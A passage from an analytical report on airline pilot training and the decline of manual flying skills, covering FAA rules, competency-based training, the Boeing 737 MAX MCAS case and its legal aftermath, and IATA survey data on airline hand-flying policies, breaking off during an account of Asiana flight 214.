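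At least one demanding proposal from 2009 did not become a general requirement. The FAA proposed that recurrent training include a line-oriented session, in which a complete crew flies a realistic trip in the simulator and deals with whatever goes wrong. The current rules let an airline using a simulator course choose between such a session and the standard list of manoeuvres. Cost may have been one reason for the change, but comparing the two texts cannot establish that.

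### Training to a standard instead of a number of hours

Fixed lists and hours give every pilot much the same session, regardless of their weaknesses. The main alternative is competency-based training, which ICAO introduced in 2006. Instructors grade pilots on a set of abilities, such as communication, decision-making and controlling the flight path by hand, and training continues until the pilot reaches the standard. Evidence-based training applies this approach to recurrent sessions, using data from accidents, routine flights and earlier training to choose what pilots should practise. A crew first flies a scenario so the instructor can identify their weaknesses, then practises set manoeuvres, and then flies further scenarios that work on those weaknesses.

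Since 2020, EU rules have let approved airlines use this method instead of the usual six-monthly checks. The United States has had its own version for longer. eCFR's *Subpart Y—Advanced Qualification Program* allows an "alternative method" of training and qualifying crews. The airline analyses what its pilots' jobs demand, designs its own programme and sends the FAA data on the results. The training cycle is normally 24 months, and the FAA can extend it to 36.

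Even the standard US rules partly follow this approach. A pilot who has an instructor's recommendation and passes the check need not complete the set hours of flight training for the aircraft. If pilots fail 20% of these checks at a training base over six months, the FAA withdraws the exemption there until the training improves.

The case for targeting is good. The same 2016 audit describes a 2013 NASA study in which pilots faced abnormal events both in the predictable script airlines usually use and with less warning, as in real life. What pilots had learned from the script did not carry over well to the surprises. A syllabus that repeats the same engine failure every six months may therefore make pilots good at that exercise without preparing them well for unexpected events.

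Airlines like targeted training because it can save simulator time while giving weak pilots more practice, but others worry that it will miss some of those pilots. Suppose, in an invented example, that ten of an airline's 100 pilots are weak at handling false airspeed readings. A fixed syllabus gives all 100 an hour of practice each. A targeted one gives the ten weak pilots five hours each and the others none, which uses half the simulator time. If instructors spot only six of the ten, the airline saves 70 hours compared with the fixed syllabus, but the other four weak pilots get no practice.

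Much therefore depends on how well instructors can identify weak pilots. In their 2025 paper to ICAO's Assembly, *Supporting Enhancements in Pilot Competence*, the United States and the pilots' federation reported that instructors grade differently, both within and between airlines, and that many find the grading too complicated to do while running a simulator session. They also argued that the method's lists of "observable behaviours" do not separate what trainers want to see from what they can observe.

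Of the 67 countries that answered an ICAO survey in 2023, 52% had not introduced competency-based training, and only 10% had introduced more than half of the framework. Airlines and schools that used it mostly did so for assessment, in addition to conventional training.

The sharpest objection to competency-based training, made in the 2025 paper, is that no trials have compared it with conventional training and no data show that it is at least as good. By contrast, when ICAO approved the multi-crew pilot licence, a new kind of licence for airline co-pilots, in 2006, it had a study of the risks and benefits and a plan to test the concept in use. Some of the industry bodies promoting competency-based training suggest that it could reduce training hours. The paper asked for such bodies to stay out of panel decisions where they have a conflict of interest, and for ICAO to keep the present minimum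 hours for a licence while competency-based and conventional training run side by side.

The pilots' federation has its own interest in long training, and without trials, nobody has shown that the existing hours are the right number either. Still, it is safer to keep the hours until there is evidence. If an airline cuts them first and the method turns out to be worse, it may learn this only from an accident. The request concerned training for a licence, though, and recurrent training in the United States has no minimum flight hours.

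### The 2016 audit and what followed

The inspector general's auditors visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81, and found that the FAA could not tell whether pilots were keeping up their manual flying. The FAA had urged airlines in 2013 to give pilots more manual flying but had never checked whether they had done so. Senior officials estimated that automation was in use 90% of the time, but admitted that no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Only two of the nine airlines analysed their own data on autopilot use.

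None of the nine airlines specified in its initial simulator programme how long pilots had to fly by hand. Only five of 19 simulator training plans specifically mentioned pilot monitoring, the skill that had failed at Buffalo. Most of the airlines covered it in general lessons on teamwork.

The auditors also found a weakness in the checks pilots must pass. The standards allow various levels of automation during take-offs, landings and emergencies, and a pilot who examined others on the FAA's behalf told the auditors that most "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to avoid making mistakes. This is one person's account, but the motive is plausible. A pass can therefore be good evidence that a pilot handles the automation well, but much weaker evidence that the pilot can fly without it.

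Two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One told pilots to fly manually only in "low-threat" environments, but its managers said their pilots hardly ever flew in such environments. Nine airlines are too few to show how common these policies were nationally, and the sample included small charter and cargo operators as well as United. The finding about the FAA does not depend on the sample, because the agency had no process for collecting the information from anyone.

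The Office of Inspector General recommended that the FAA define measures airlines could use to train and evaluate monitoring, and that it set standards for judging whether pilots get enough manual practice. The FAA declined to base training on such measures but promised guidance on monitoring duties. It accepted the second recommendation and said the 2013 rule already dealt with it. The auditors were not satisfied, because the FAA had not explained how it knew the new exercises would be enough, and they left both recommendations open.

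Since then, the FAA has published the guidance on monitoring (January 2017), the second alert on manual flying (May 2017) and the circular on flight path management (2022). The six exercises became compulsory in 2019. These changes should give pilots better training than they had in 2016. But the training rules in force in July 2026 still do not require airlines to measure how much their pilots fly by hand, and they set no minimum for it outside the simulator. The FAA would therefore find the auditors' question almost as hard to answer today.

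The rules may also be enforced less strictly than they are written. The Senate Commerce Committee heard from 57 whistleblowers, many of them FAA employees, and reported that managers sometimes overruled inspectors in an airline's favour. It also found that in several cases poorly trained inspectors had approved airline examiners who should not have qualified, and that those examiners then appeared to have issued improper type ratings. Whistleblowers come forward because something has gone wrong, so their evidence cannot be used to estimate how often inspectors do the job properly.

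### Changes pending in late 2026

ICAO is still discussing how to follow up on Circular 361, its automation study. In 2025 its flight operations panel took up automation dependency and competency-based training for all licences, according to the air traffic controllers' federation (IFATCA, 2026). Circulars are not binding, so to turn the study's findings into a standard, ICAO would have to draft an amendment, consult its member countries and have its Council adopt the amendment. Each country would then need to change its own rules.

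The US Congress kept the 1,500-hour requirement when it renewed the FAA's powers in 2024, but ordered the agency to create an Enhanced Qualification Program, in which airlines would give candidates for the reduced-hours certificate extra training before they start work. The training would cover automation, teamwork and airline procedures, and include simulator scenarios. It would address the complaint that hours in a light aircraft are poor preparation for a jet. Ryan's *GAO Urges FAA To Set Timeline on Pilot Training Initiatives* reports that the FAA had not issued the program's requirements when GAO reviewed its progress in 2026, and that GAO asked it to publish a timetable.

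The FAA is also reviewing its rules for certificated flight schools, which it last revised substantially in 1997. It took comments until April 2026 and planned to publish its findings later that year, according to AVweb's *FAA Invites Public Engagement on Part 141 Overhaul*. Better schools would strengthen the early training that Casner and colleagues were worried about. Both US projects concern people who have not yet joined an airline, and neither would give a working captain more practice at flying by hand.

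## The Boeing 737 MAX: avoiding simulator training as a design goal

A manufacturer can influence how much training pilots will need while it is still designing an aircraft. Boeing wanted pilots of the 737 Next Generation (NG), the previous model, to switch to the 737 MAX without any simulator training, and it weighed design choices against that goal. After two MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people, a congressional committee obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. The records include contract terms and private messages, which makes them unusually good evidence of motive.

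### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient A320, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft in reply. It put larger, more efficient engines on the 737 instead. The 737 dates from 1967 and sits so low that these engines would not fit in the old position, so engineers mounted them further forward and higher. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), this changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. If pilots added power when the nose was already high, it rose further, towards a stall.

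A second problem appeared in a tight, high-speed turn that the FAA requires for certification. As test pilots pulled back on the control column, they felt its resistance weaken, but the rules require the force to change smoothly. Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, which did not solve the problem, and then turned to software. This software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that balances the aircraft nose-up or nose-down.

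MCAS worked only while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and its purpose was to correct the aircraft's handling. This makes it different from the automation that deprives pilots of practice.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how MCAS could act repeatedly. When the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. If the angle still appeared too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS acted again. Repeating the movement is reasonable when an aircraft is close to a stall, but MCAS read only one of the two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, so a sensor stuck on a high reading would set it off again after every correction.

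### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty left angle-of-attack sensor. A Florida repair firm had reconditioned the sensor and left it with a 21-degree error, which nobody caught when it was installed. As the nose lifted for take-off, the captain's stick shaker began to warn of a stall, and his speed and height readings disagreed with the first officer's. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. Later in the flight, this happened more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots did not fully counter the last few nose-down movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

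Another crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several nose-down movements, that captain noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself and used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. When he reconnected the motor, the problem returned, so he disconnected it again. The crew adjusted the trim by hand for the rest of the flight. They coped without knowing that MCAS existed, so a good human backup could overcome the fault. After landing, the captain reported the speed and height alerts and a warning light to an engineer, but the faulty sensor was still on the aircraft when flight 610 left.

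Both crews should have received a cockpit message that the two sensors disagreed. Boeing had made the message standard, but by mistake it worked only if the airline had bought an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not. The House committee found that several Boeing employees knew before the Lion Air crash that the message was missing from most of the fleet, and that the company had not told airlines or the FAA.

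On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to add details to the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes using the cutout switches. The order did not mention MCAS.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Its left sensor soon read 59 degrees higher than the right one, and the same warnings began. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly corrected it. After MCAS activated a second time, the crew discussed the cutout switches and evidently used them, as the FAA had advised. But the aircraft was still badly out of balance, and air pressure on the stabiliser made the manual trim wheel hard to turn, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. The pilots switched the trim motor back on and briefly trimmed nose-up. Five seconds later MCAS acted again, and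 the aircraft dived into the ground six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

### The Southwest contract and the shortage of simulators

In December 2011 Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines, its first US customer for the MAX, $1m for each aircraft delivered if Southwest's pilots could not, for any reason, fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. If the FAA required more than ten hours of training, or any time in a simulator, Boeing would also reimburse Southwest's direct training costs beyond ten hours.

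The House committee calculates that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400m. This appears to count 395 aircraft, made up of the 34 MAXs Southwest already had, 246 firm orders and 115 options. Without the options, the figure would be $280m. Even that may overstate the cost of requiring simulator training alone, because pilots who had completed a simulator course could presumably have flown both variants interchangeably, and Boeing might then have owed only the extra training costs. The larger sum was certainly at risk if the FAA had decided that the two aircraft were too different for pilots to alternate between them.

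The programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, and its chief engineer, Michael Teal, told the committee that they had not taken part in the negotiations and knew little about the contract. Their testimony weakens any claim that this clause drove their decisions. But the commercial reason for avoiding simulator training did not depend on one contract. Leverkuhn acknowledged that Boeing would have had to compensate airlines in some way if it had missed the goal.

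He also pointed to the shortage of simulators. The simulator's maker announced delivery of the first full-flight simulator for the MAX in November 2017, a month after Southwest began flying the aircraft with passengers. By January 2020 there were 34 in the world. Southwest had three for almost 10,000 pilots, and American Airlines had one for its 4,200 pilots on the 737. If every pair of pilots had needed a three-hour session, and the simulators had run 20 hours a day only for this training, Southwest would have taken about 250 days to train everyone and American about 315. Airlines would have had new aircraft but too few pilots qualified to fly them. Boeing's promise probably worsened the shortage, since airlines had little reason to order simulators they had been told they would not need.

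Boeing began making that promise well before the FAA had ruled. Slides for Ethiopian Airlines in March 2014 described the training as "limited to Level B", the computer-course level, with a small note that this depended on certification. A July 2014 press release omitted that condition and announced that NG pilots would not need a simulator course. The claim was unusual enough that an official at Rockwell Collins, another aerospace company, asked the FAA in April 2015 whether it had agreed. The FAA had not, and it did not make even a provisional decision until August 2016.

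### How the goal affected the design

Teal told the committee that Level B was "a design objective". In May 2013 he wrote to senior colleagues that Level B differences training had to stay within 16 hours. He listed several concerns, including an autopilot change that MCAS had made necessary. Seven years later he told the committee that he did not recall MCAS ever being a concern for training.

A group of employees met that same month to discuss the problem. One of them summarized the discussion on 7 June, writing that if they stressed that MCAS was new, there might be "greater certification and training impact". Boeing described MCAS as an extension of an existing function, the speed trim system, which was technically true. But the employee's reason for describing it that way was to avoid the extra work a new function might bring.

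Boeing denies hiding the system. Its lawyers told the committee in 2020 that employees had repeatedly described MCAS to the FAA, foreign regulators and airlines, by name and as "new". An international panel of aviation authorities that reviewed the certification agreed that the FAA knew something about MCAS, but found that the information had reached separate groups in fragments. The panel also found that the FAA would probably have examined the system more closely if it had known more.

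In March 2016, the programme's leaders approved a change that made MCAS work at lower speeds as well, where it could move the stabiliser further. Hours later, on 30 March, Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. He described it as working far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed. Its specialists on pilot training did not learn how much more powerful MCAS had become until after the Lion Air crash. The timing does not prove that Forkner knew the details of the redesign when he made the request.

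The training goal affected other equipment too. Boeing left out synthetic airspeed, which estimates the aircraft's speed from other data and can expose a false reading. The House committee attributes this partly to cost and partly to fear that the feature would lead to simulator training. If the committee is right, the attempt to save on training deprived pilots of a tool that would have made it easier for them to back up the automation. Boeing also dropped a planned light that would have shown when MCAS had failed, but its chief engineer for airliners said the reason was technical, since an existing speed trim light already covered that failure.

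The exchange most relevant to pilots' skill was in July 2014, when Forkner and a colleague were writing checklists for a different system, which warned pilots about excessive bank. Forkner wanted the wording that carried "the least risk to Level B", and proposed presenting one trimming technique to the regulator as a basic and intuitive skill. His colleague feared it was no longer intuitive for younger pilots or those who had come to rely on automation. "Probably true," Forkner answered, "but it's the box we're painted into with the Level B training requirements."

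Two people at Boeing suspected that pilots lacked a skill, but one of them was ready to assume they had it because the alternative was more training. This was a single exchange about one checklist, and neither man had measured pilots' ability. Still, the suspicion was reasonable, and the usual way to test it would have been to watch ordinary airline pilots try the technique in a simulator.

### The FAA's objections and its decision

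The FAA group in Seattle that evaluated pilot training did not accept Boeing's plan at first. In a May 2015 memo, it named six systems that might require more than Level B training and thought three of them would probably require a simulator. The group also noted that Boeing had argued for three years that it could not meet the latest certification rules because of their effect on training. It added that manufacturers commonly asked for minimal training because of the cost to their customers. The group did not list MCAS, because Boeing's description of it, and the weaker version then planned, had given little cause for concern.

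Forkner's emails show how much he thought was at stake. In February 2015 he asked Leverkuhn and Teal to intervene with the FAA, saying that any training requirement above Level B would be "unrecoverable" for the first customers without enough simulators. In November he called losing Level B for the bank-warning system "a planet-killer for the MAX". He had already predicted that he would personally be blamed.

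In August 2016, after test flights, the FAA group provisionally approved Level B. It was satisfied that Boeing had dealt with its concerns, and its change of mind alone is not evidence of improper pressure. The following month, Boeing gave Forkner's team an internal award, partly for its role in developing the training. The FAA later estimated that pilots could complete the computer course in about two hours.

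Airlines outside the United States could still choose to train their pilots in a simulator, and Forkner tried to dissuade them. In March 2017 he told a sales director that Boeing would confront any regulator who tried to require a simulator: "Boeing will not allow that to happen." In June he told an airline considering a three-hour simulator session that there was "absolutely no reason" for one and that it would burden the airline's operation. The airline, whose name is redacted in the published emails, dropped the idea. Around the same time he complained to a colleague that Lion Air might need a simulator, perhaps "because of their own stupidity". That December, after discouraging another foreign airline, he boasted that he had saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$".

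Some airlines therefore wanted to spend more on training than Boeing thought they should. This suggests that Boeing had its own reason to keep the course short, besides airlines' demand for cheap training, because if one airline used a simulator, others or their regulators could have asked for the same.

### The ten-second test

Boeing's safety assessment classed an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. The classification depended on Boeing's assumptions about what pilots would do, and the NTSB compared those assumptions with the recorded flights.

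| What Boeing assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement | The stick shaker and conflicting speed and height readings competed for their attention |
| They could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure | The Lion Air crew did so many times before losing control |
| They would trim away the heavy control forces immediately | The Ethiopian captain only partly corrected the first movement |
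| They would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser | Neither accident crew did so at the first movement, and the Ethiopian crew later turned the motor back on |

When Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, its engineers made the stabiliser move but did not simulate a broken sensor, so the pilots experienced none of the other warnings that a broken sensor would cause. The tests therefore measured how pilots respond to one clear problem, not how they work out which of several problems matters most, as the accident crews had to do.

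Even in these easier conditions, one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic", according to an internal email from November 2012. Boeing's documents listed a reaction slower than ten seconds as catastrophic because the crew could no longer stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. Boeing still went on to assume that pilots would react within four seconds, according to Aviation Week. It did not tell the FAA about the slow response, and no rule specifically required it to.

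One slow response does not establish how often pilots would fail to respond in time. A second test pilot reacted faster and wanted more analysis, and MCAS changed considerably after 2012. But a "major" classification is hard to defend if such a failure would destroy the aircraft and pilots fail more than about once in 10,000 times. If pilots failed only once in 10,000 times, the chance of seeing a failure in ten simulator sessions would be about one in 1,000. Boeing therefore had good reason to test more pilots, preferably ones who were not test pilots.

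In the email, one employee also asked whether pilots would respond quickly enough "with pilot training/knowledge" of the system. Boeing later kept the four-second assumption and removed the system from the manual, so most pilots had neither training on the system nor knowledge of it.

It is less clear whether Boeing properly checked its classification after expanding MCAS in 2016. Aviation Week reports that the company did not repeat its safety assessments, but the NTSB says that pilots re-evaluated the preliminary hazard assessments in a moving simulator and left the classification unchanged.

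In September 2019 the NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations. It wanted Boeing to reconsider every MAX assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly to an unwanted control movement, taking account of all the alerts that might accompany the fault. It also wanted other manufacturers to do the same for their airliners, and the FAA to alert foreign regulators to the problem. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots and to write those methods into its rules. Finally, it asked the FAA to set standards for systems that show pilots which action to take first when many alerts go off together, and then to require that such systems be installed.

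NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said in a statement that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA had expected. The NTSB's report did not assess whether the pilots had performed well. It treated training as one of several remedies, since manufacturers could also improve designs or procedures, depending on the case.

### Boeing's defence

Leverkuhn and Teal said they pursued Level B for safety. Leverkuhn said a pilot might fly an NG from Houston to Kansas City and then a MAX to Detroit, and should not have to keep remembering which one it was. Teal called the cost of the training minor and said that a regulator's decision to require a higher level would have shown that Boeing had failed to meet its requirements for a safe aircraft.

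The argument has some merit, because similarity reduces the risk that a pilot will cause an accident by reaching for a control where it used to be or following the old procedure in the new aircraft. If regulators have all the relevant information and decide that a short course is enough, their decision is good evidence that the manufacturer has made the two variants similar enough. But a Level B rating is no longer useful evidence of similarity once employees describe a new system as an old one to obtain it. Similarity also doesn't justify talking an airline out of a simulator session, because the session would not have made the two aircraft any less alike.

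Much of this evidence comes from a report by the committee's Democratic majority staff, who chose which messages to quote from a very large collection. The quotations are damaging, but other messages might have shown employees who worried about safety and got what they asked for. The programme's leaders said they had not known about Forkner's messages, and he did not report to either of them. The committee replies that he was doing what management had made clear it wanted. The award supports that view to some extent, though it came before his efforts to dissuade airlines in 2017. Boeing apologised for the messages in January 2020 and called them inconsistent with its values.

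Federal prosecutors charged Forkner with fraud in 2021, and a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. The acquittal is a good reason not to treat him as the person who caused the crashes. What he wrote about simulators and money can still be evidence of a commercial motive, even though prosecutors did not prove a crime.

Boeing could also say that it had followed the rules. Its four-second figure matched accepted FAA standards, and a draft FAA review written between the two crashes found that it had met all certification requirements, although the draft also questioned the assumptions about pilots' reactions. Most of the other inquiries focused on the design of MCAS and on how the FAA supervised its approval. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that the original MCAS was "fatally flawed" and should never have been approved.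 On this view, poor training was a secondary problem. A version of MCAS that compared two sensors and acted only once would probably have prevented both crashes, even if the crews had practised very little.

### Whether simulator training would have helped

If the FAA had required a simulator session in 2016, the session would probably have covered the bank warnings and other systems that had worried the agency's specialists. MCAS was not among them, and it was soon left out of the manual too. A pilot could have completed the session and still known nothing about MCAS, the system that caused the crashes.

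The session might have helped indirectly if it had combined a runaway stabiliser with a stick shaker and false airspeed readings. Pilots can practise switching off the stabiliser's motor without knowing which computer is moving it, and the crew of the earlier Lion Air flight switched it off without that knowledge. But instructors would have had little reason to combine these faults unless they knew that one broken sensor could cause them all. The Ethiopian pilots knew about the cutout switches but still could not restore the aircraft's balance by hand.

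The early simulators also had faults. In February 2018 an employee counted 180 simulator discrepancies at Boeing's site near London, and two colleagues agreed that they would not put their families on an aircraft whose pilots had trained in a MAX simulator. Boeing has since said that all its MAX simulators work effectively.

Training that included MCAS would have been much more likely to help. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who specialises in how people work with automation, told Congress that pilots should have experienced MCAS and its failures in a simulator and practised recovering from them. Pilots still had difficulties after MCAS became widely known. The New York Times reported in January 2020 that pilots in Boeing's simulator tests were not using the right emergency procedures, and Boeing cited its test results when it changed its position on training.

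In *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the families' lawyer goes further and writes that the families proved in court that honest disclosure to the FAA would have led to training that prevented both crashes. He is an advocate for one side, but the judge did accept that Boeing's crime had directly harmed the people on board, and so treated them as its victims. This reasoning depends first on disclosure and then on training. Boeing's wish to avoid simulator training may have done more damage by discouraging people from drawing attention to MCAS than by cutting a few hours of practice.

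### What changed after the crashes

Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it compares both sensors and no longer activates repeatedly, and restored the missing alert. In January 2020 it recommended simulator training for every MAX pilot, a requirement it had spent years trying to avoid. The FAA required this training when it allowed the aircraft to fly again that November.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act calls for better documentation of pilots' response times and requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that, like MCAS, can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. It also calls for pilots from the airlines that will fly a new aircraft to help evaluate it, which should make the pilots tested more like those on whom the safety argument depends. The Act does not stop a manufacturer from promising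 customers a short training course or from making that a design goal.

By January 2020 Boeing had estimated the cost of the crashes and the grounding at $19bn, about 48 times the most it could have owed Southwest. Judged by that contract alone, the risk made financial sense only if Boeing thought the chance of such a loss was below about 2%. Boeing probably never made this calculation, because it had assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would cope. The case is therefore weak evidence that a company will accept crashes because others bear the losses, but much better evidence that a commercial goal can influence how carefully people check a convenient assumption.

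The criminal case against Boeing lasted more than five years. The Justice Department charged the company in 2021 with conspiring to defraud the government, but agreed not to prosecute if it paid a settlement and improved its compliance with anti-fraud laws. In 2024, after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX, prosecutors decided Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. In May 2025 the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea and asked the judge to dismiss the charge. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports the department's argument that a jury might have acquitted Boeing.

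Under the new deal, Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6m fine, put $444.5m into a fund for the victims' families, and spend $455m on compliance, safety and quality, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he believed he had no power to refuse, although he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". Dozens of families appealed. Boeing's lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 other families had supported the agreement.

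The charge against Boeing never went before a jury. The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled against the families on 31 March 2026 and refused in May to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

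## How airlines decide on training and manual flying

Boeing tried to keep the MAX course short, but each airline decides how its pilots stay in practice. It chooses how much simulator time to buy, and it writes the operator policy that determines whether pilots may switch off the automation on ordinary flights. Simulator time is expensive, while hand-flying a trip the airline is making anyway costs very little, so a wish to save money cannot explain both decisions in the same way.

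### What hand-flying costs an airline

To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose a short-haul pilot makes 300 flights a year and is the pilot flying on half of them. Five extra minutes of hand-flying on one in five of those 150 flights adds 2.5 hours of practice a year. If the aircraft burns 40 kg of fuel a minute, fuel costs $1 a kilogram, and less precise flying wastes 5% of the fuel burned in those five minutes, the practice costs $10 a flight. That is $300 a year for each pilot, compared with $4,000 per pilot for one more simulator session in the earlier example.

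Mistakes would add to the cost, because a crew whose approach is too fast, too high or badly lined up near the ground should go around, which burns fuel and delays passengers. If hand-flying caused one extra go-around in every 100 of these flights, at $3,000 each, the yearly cost per pilot would rise to $1,200. That is still far less than the cost of the simulator session, although the session would also cover emergencies.

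An airline that wanted the cheapest practice would therefore encourage hand-flying on ordinary flights and buy less simulator time. If it discourages hand-flying, it either has another reason or puts a much higher price on fuel, precision and mistakes than in this example.

### Policies on manual flying

The ICAO panel behind Circular 361 reviewed the policies of 40 airlines, a small part of the industry, and found that several required pilots to use the highest level of automation. IATA, the airlines' trade body, had already asked thousands of pilots similar questions in 2019 and published the answers in *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills* (2020).

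IATA sent its 42-question survey to more than 8,000 people in aviation, and 5,650 pilots responded, 56% of them captains. It did not explain how it chose the recipients. Of the pilots who gave their region, 30% worked in Europe and 26% in the Middle East and North Africa, but only 4% in North America, and IATA conceded that this spread was "not quite adequate". Many pilots also stopped partway through, so some of the questions on training received only about 3,000 responses.

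The best-known result is that 36% said their airline's policy allowed and supported manual flying "without any limitations". When IATA next asked whether the policy allowed manual flying within specific limits, 69% said yes, so the first result doesn't mean that the other 64% worked under a ban. IATA noted that the two sets of answers are inconsistent, since nearly every airline has some limit, even if only the manufacturer's.

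In a later question, pilots could tick several descriptions of their airline's policy, which gives a clearer picture. Of the 4,044 who answered, 58% said their airline encouraged manual flying when weather, traffic and workload allowed. But 31% said their airline wanted the autopilot on as soon as possible after take-off and off as late as possible before landing, which leaves only a few minutes of manual flying practice on a long-haul flight.

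The regions differ widely.

| Region | Pilots who answered | Policy supports manual flying without limits |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1,584 | 57% |
| North America | 222 | 55% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 697 | 38% |
| Africa | 195 | 38% |
| North Asia | 111 | 31% |
| Asia Pacific | 1,020 | 29% |
| Commonwealth of Independent States | 67 | 25% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 1,346 | 13% |

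These figures count pilots, so one large airline with many respondents can dominate a region. The worldwide figure also depends heavily on who replied. Without the Middle East and North Africa, it would be 44% instead of 36%.

Many pilots never practise the most demanding kind of hand-flying, even where the policy allows it. Just over half of those who answered said they flew no approaches with the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director all off.

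Pilots were worried about this long before IATA's survey. In a 1998 Australian report cited by the Flight Safety Foundation, 43% of pilots said their manual flying had declined after they moved to highly automated aircraft.

In 2025 the consultancy International Development of Technology surveyed airline managers who make these decisions. Halldale describes the respondents as heads of training, training managers and chief pilots, but gives the number of airlines as both 22 and 23 and does not explain how the consultancy recruited them. Some 30%, or about seven airlines, admitted they had limited knowledge of how well their pilots flew by hand. Only 17%, or about four, confined manual flying training to the simulator.

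All the European airlines claimed to know how proficient their pilots were. The company's president, Sunjoo Advani, doubted some of these answers because the airlines left the monitoring of proficiency to their safety departments instead of their training departments. Managers also have some reason to present their own airline favourably. The company planned a completely anonymous survey for 2026.

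### Reasons other than money

Airlines often restrict hand-flying for the same reasons pilots avoid it. When pilots described their airline's limits to IATA, they mostly mentioned poor visibility and bad weather. Those were also the most common reasons they gave for choosing not to fly by hand, followed by heavy traffic and fatigue.

Hand-flying also makes more work for the other pilot. About 82% of respondents said it affected how the crew worked together, and many said it left the monitoring pilot with more tasks and less time to watch the flight. An airline that allows more practice therefore accepts slightly more risk on today's flight so that the pilot will cope better with a failure that may never happen. A cautious manager could decide against more practice on safety grounds alone.

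Many airports have also replaced simple departure and arrival routes with complicated ones designed for aircraft that follow a computed path, and some have strict noise rules. Many pilots told IATA that they did not favour hand-flying in these conditions, because of the workload.

Some of the strongest comments were about blame. Several pilots said that managers punished people for deviations flagged by flight data monitoring, with warning letters and even dismissals. One wrote that his manuals seemed to encourage manual flying but the safety culture discouraged it. Angry pilots are probably more likely to write comments, so the comments can't show how common this is. But some of the managers surveyed in 2025 also reported that their pilots feared punishment, so the concern is harder to dismiss as a workforce complaint.

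A written policy that freely allows manual flying may therefore change little. IATA recommended that airlines use flight data to monitor manual flying without punishing pilots for what the data show. This would cost almost nothing, but managers would have to tolerate more recorded deviations.

Efficiency is the closest thing to a financial motive in IATA's report, which notes that some airlines require as much automation as possible to make flights more efficient as well as safer. IATA did not ask pilots about cost directly. It gave them eight possible causes of declining manual skill to rank, and saving money was not among them. Airline policy came first for 35% of those who ranked it, ahead of lack of practice (23%) and fatigue (17%). Only 9% put inadequate training first. (IATA's table prints 5.25% for airline policy, but 1,129 of 3,203 answers is 35%.)

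Caution, or a belief that the automation flies better, seems a more likely explanation than saving money for the restrictive policies in the Middle East. Pilots there reported the least freedom to fly manually, yet the region has several wealthy state-owned airlines with modern fleets. If saving money explained restrictive policies generally, the airlines with the least money should have the strictest rules. IATA did not name airlines, so its data cannot show whether they do.

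### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died and 49 people suffered serious injuries, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The NTSB's investigation report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), is the clearest official account of a crash at an airline whose policy discouraged manual flying.

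The captain at the controls was experienced but had fewer than 50 hours on the 777, and an instructor was supervising him. The weather was clear, but the radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to manage the descent visually. AirlineReporter's *Takeaways from the NTSB Asiana 214 Report* (2014) points out that the investigators did not count the outage as a contributing factor, because any qualified pilot should be able to land without the beam.

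The aircraft was too high, and the captain selected an autopilot mode that would have made it climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In that combination of modes, the autothrottle stopped controlling the speed, and none of the pilots noticed. The aircraft sank below the correct path and slowed to about 30 knots under its target speed. The crew tried to go around only when they were less than 100 feet up.

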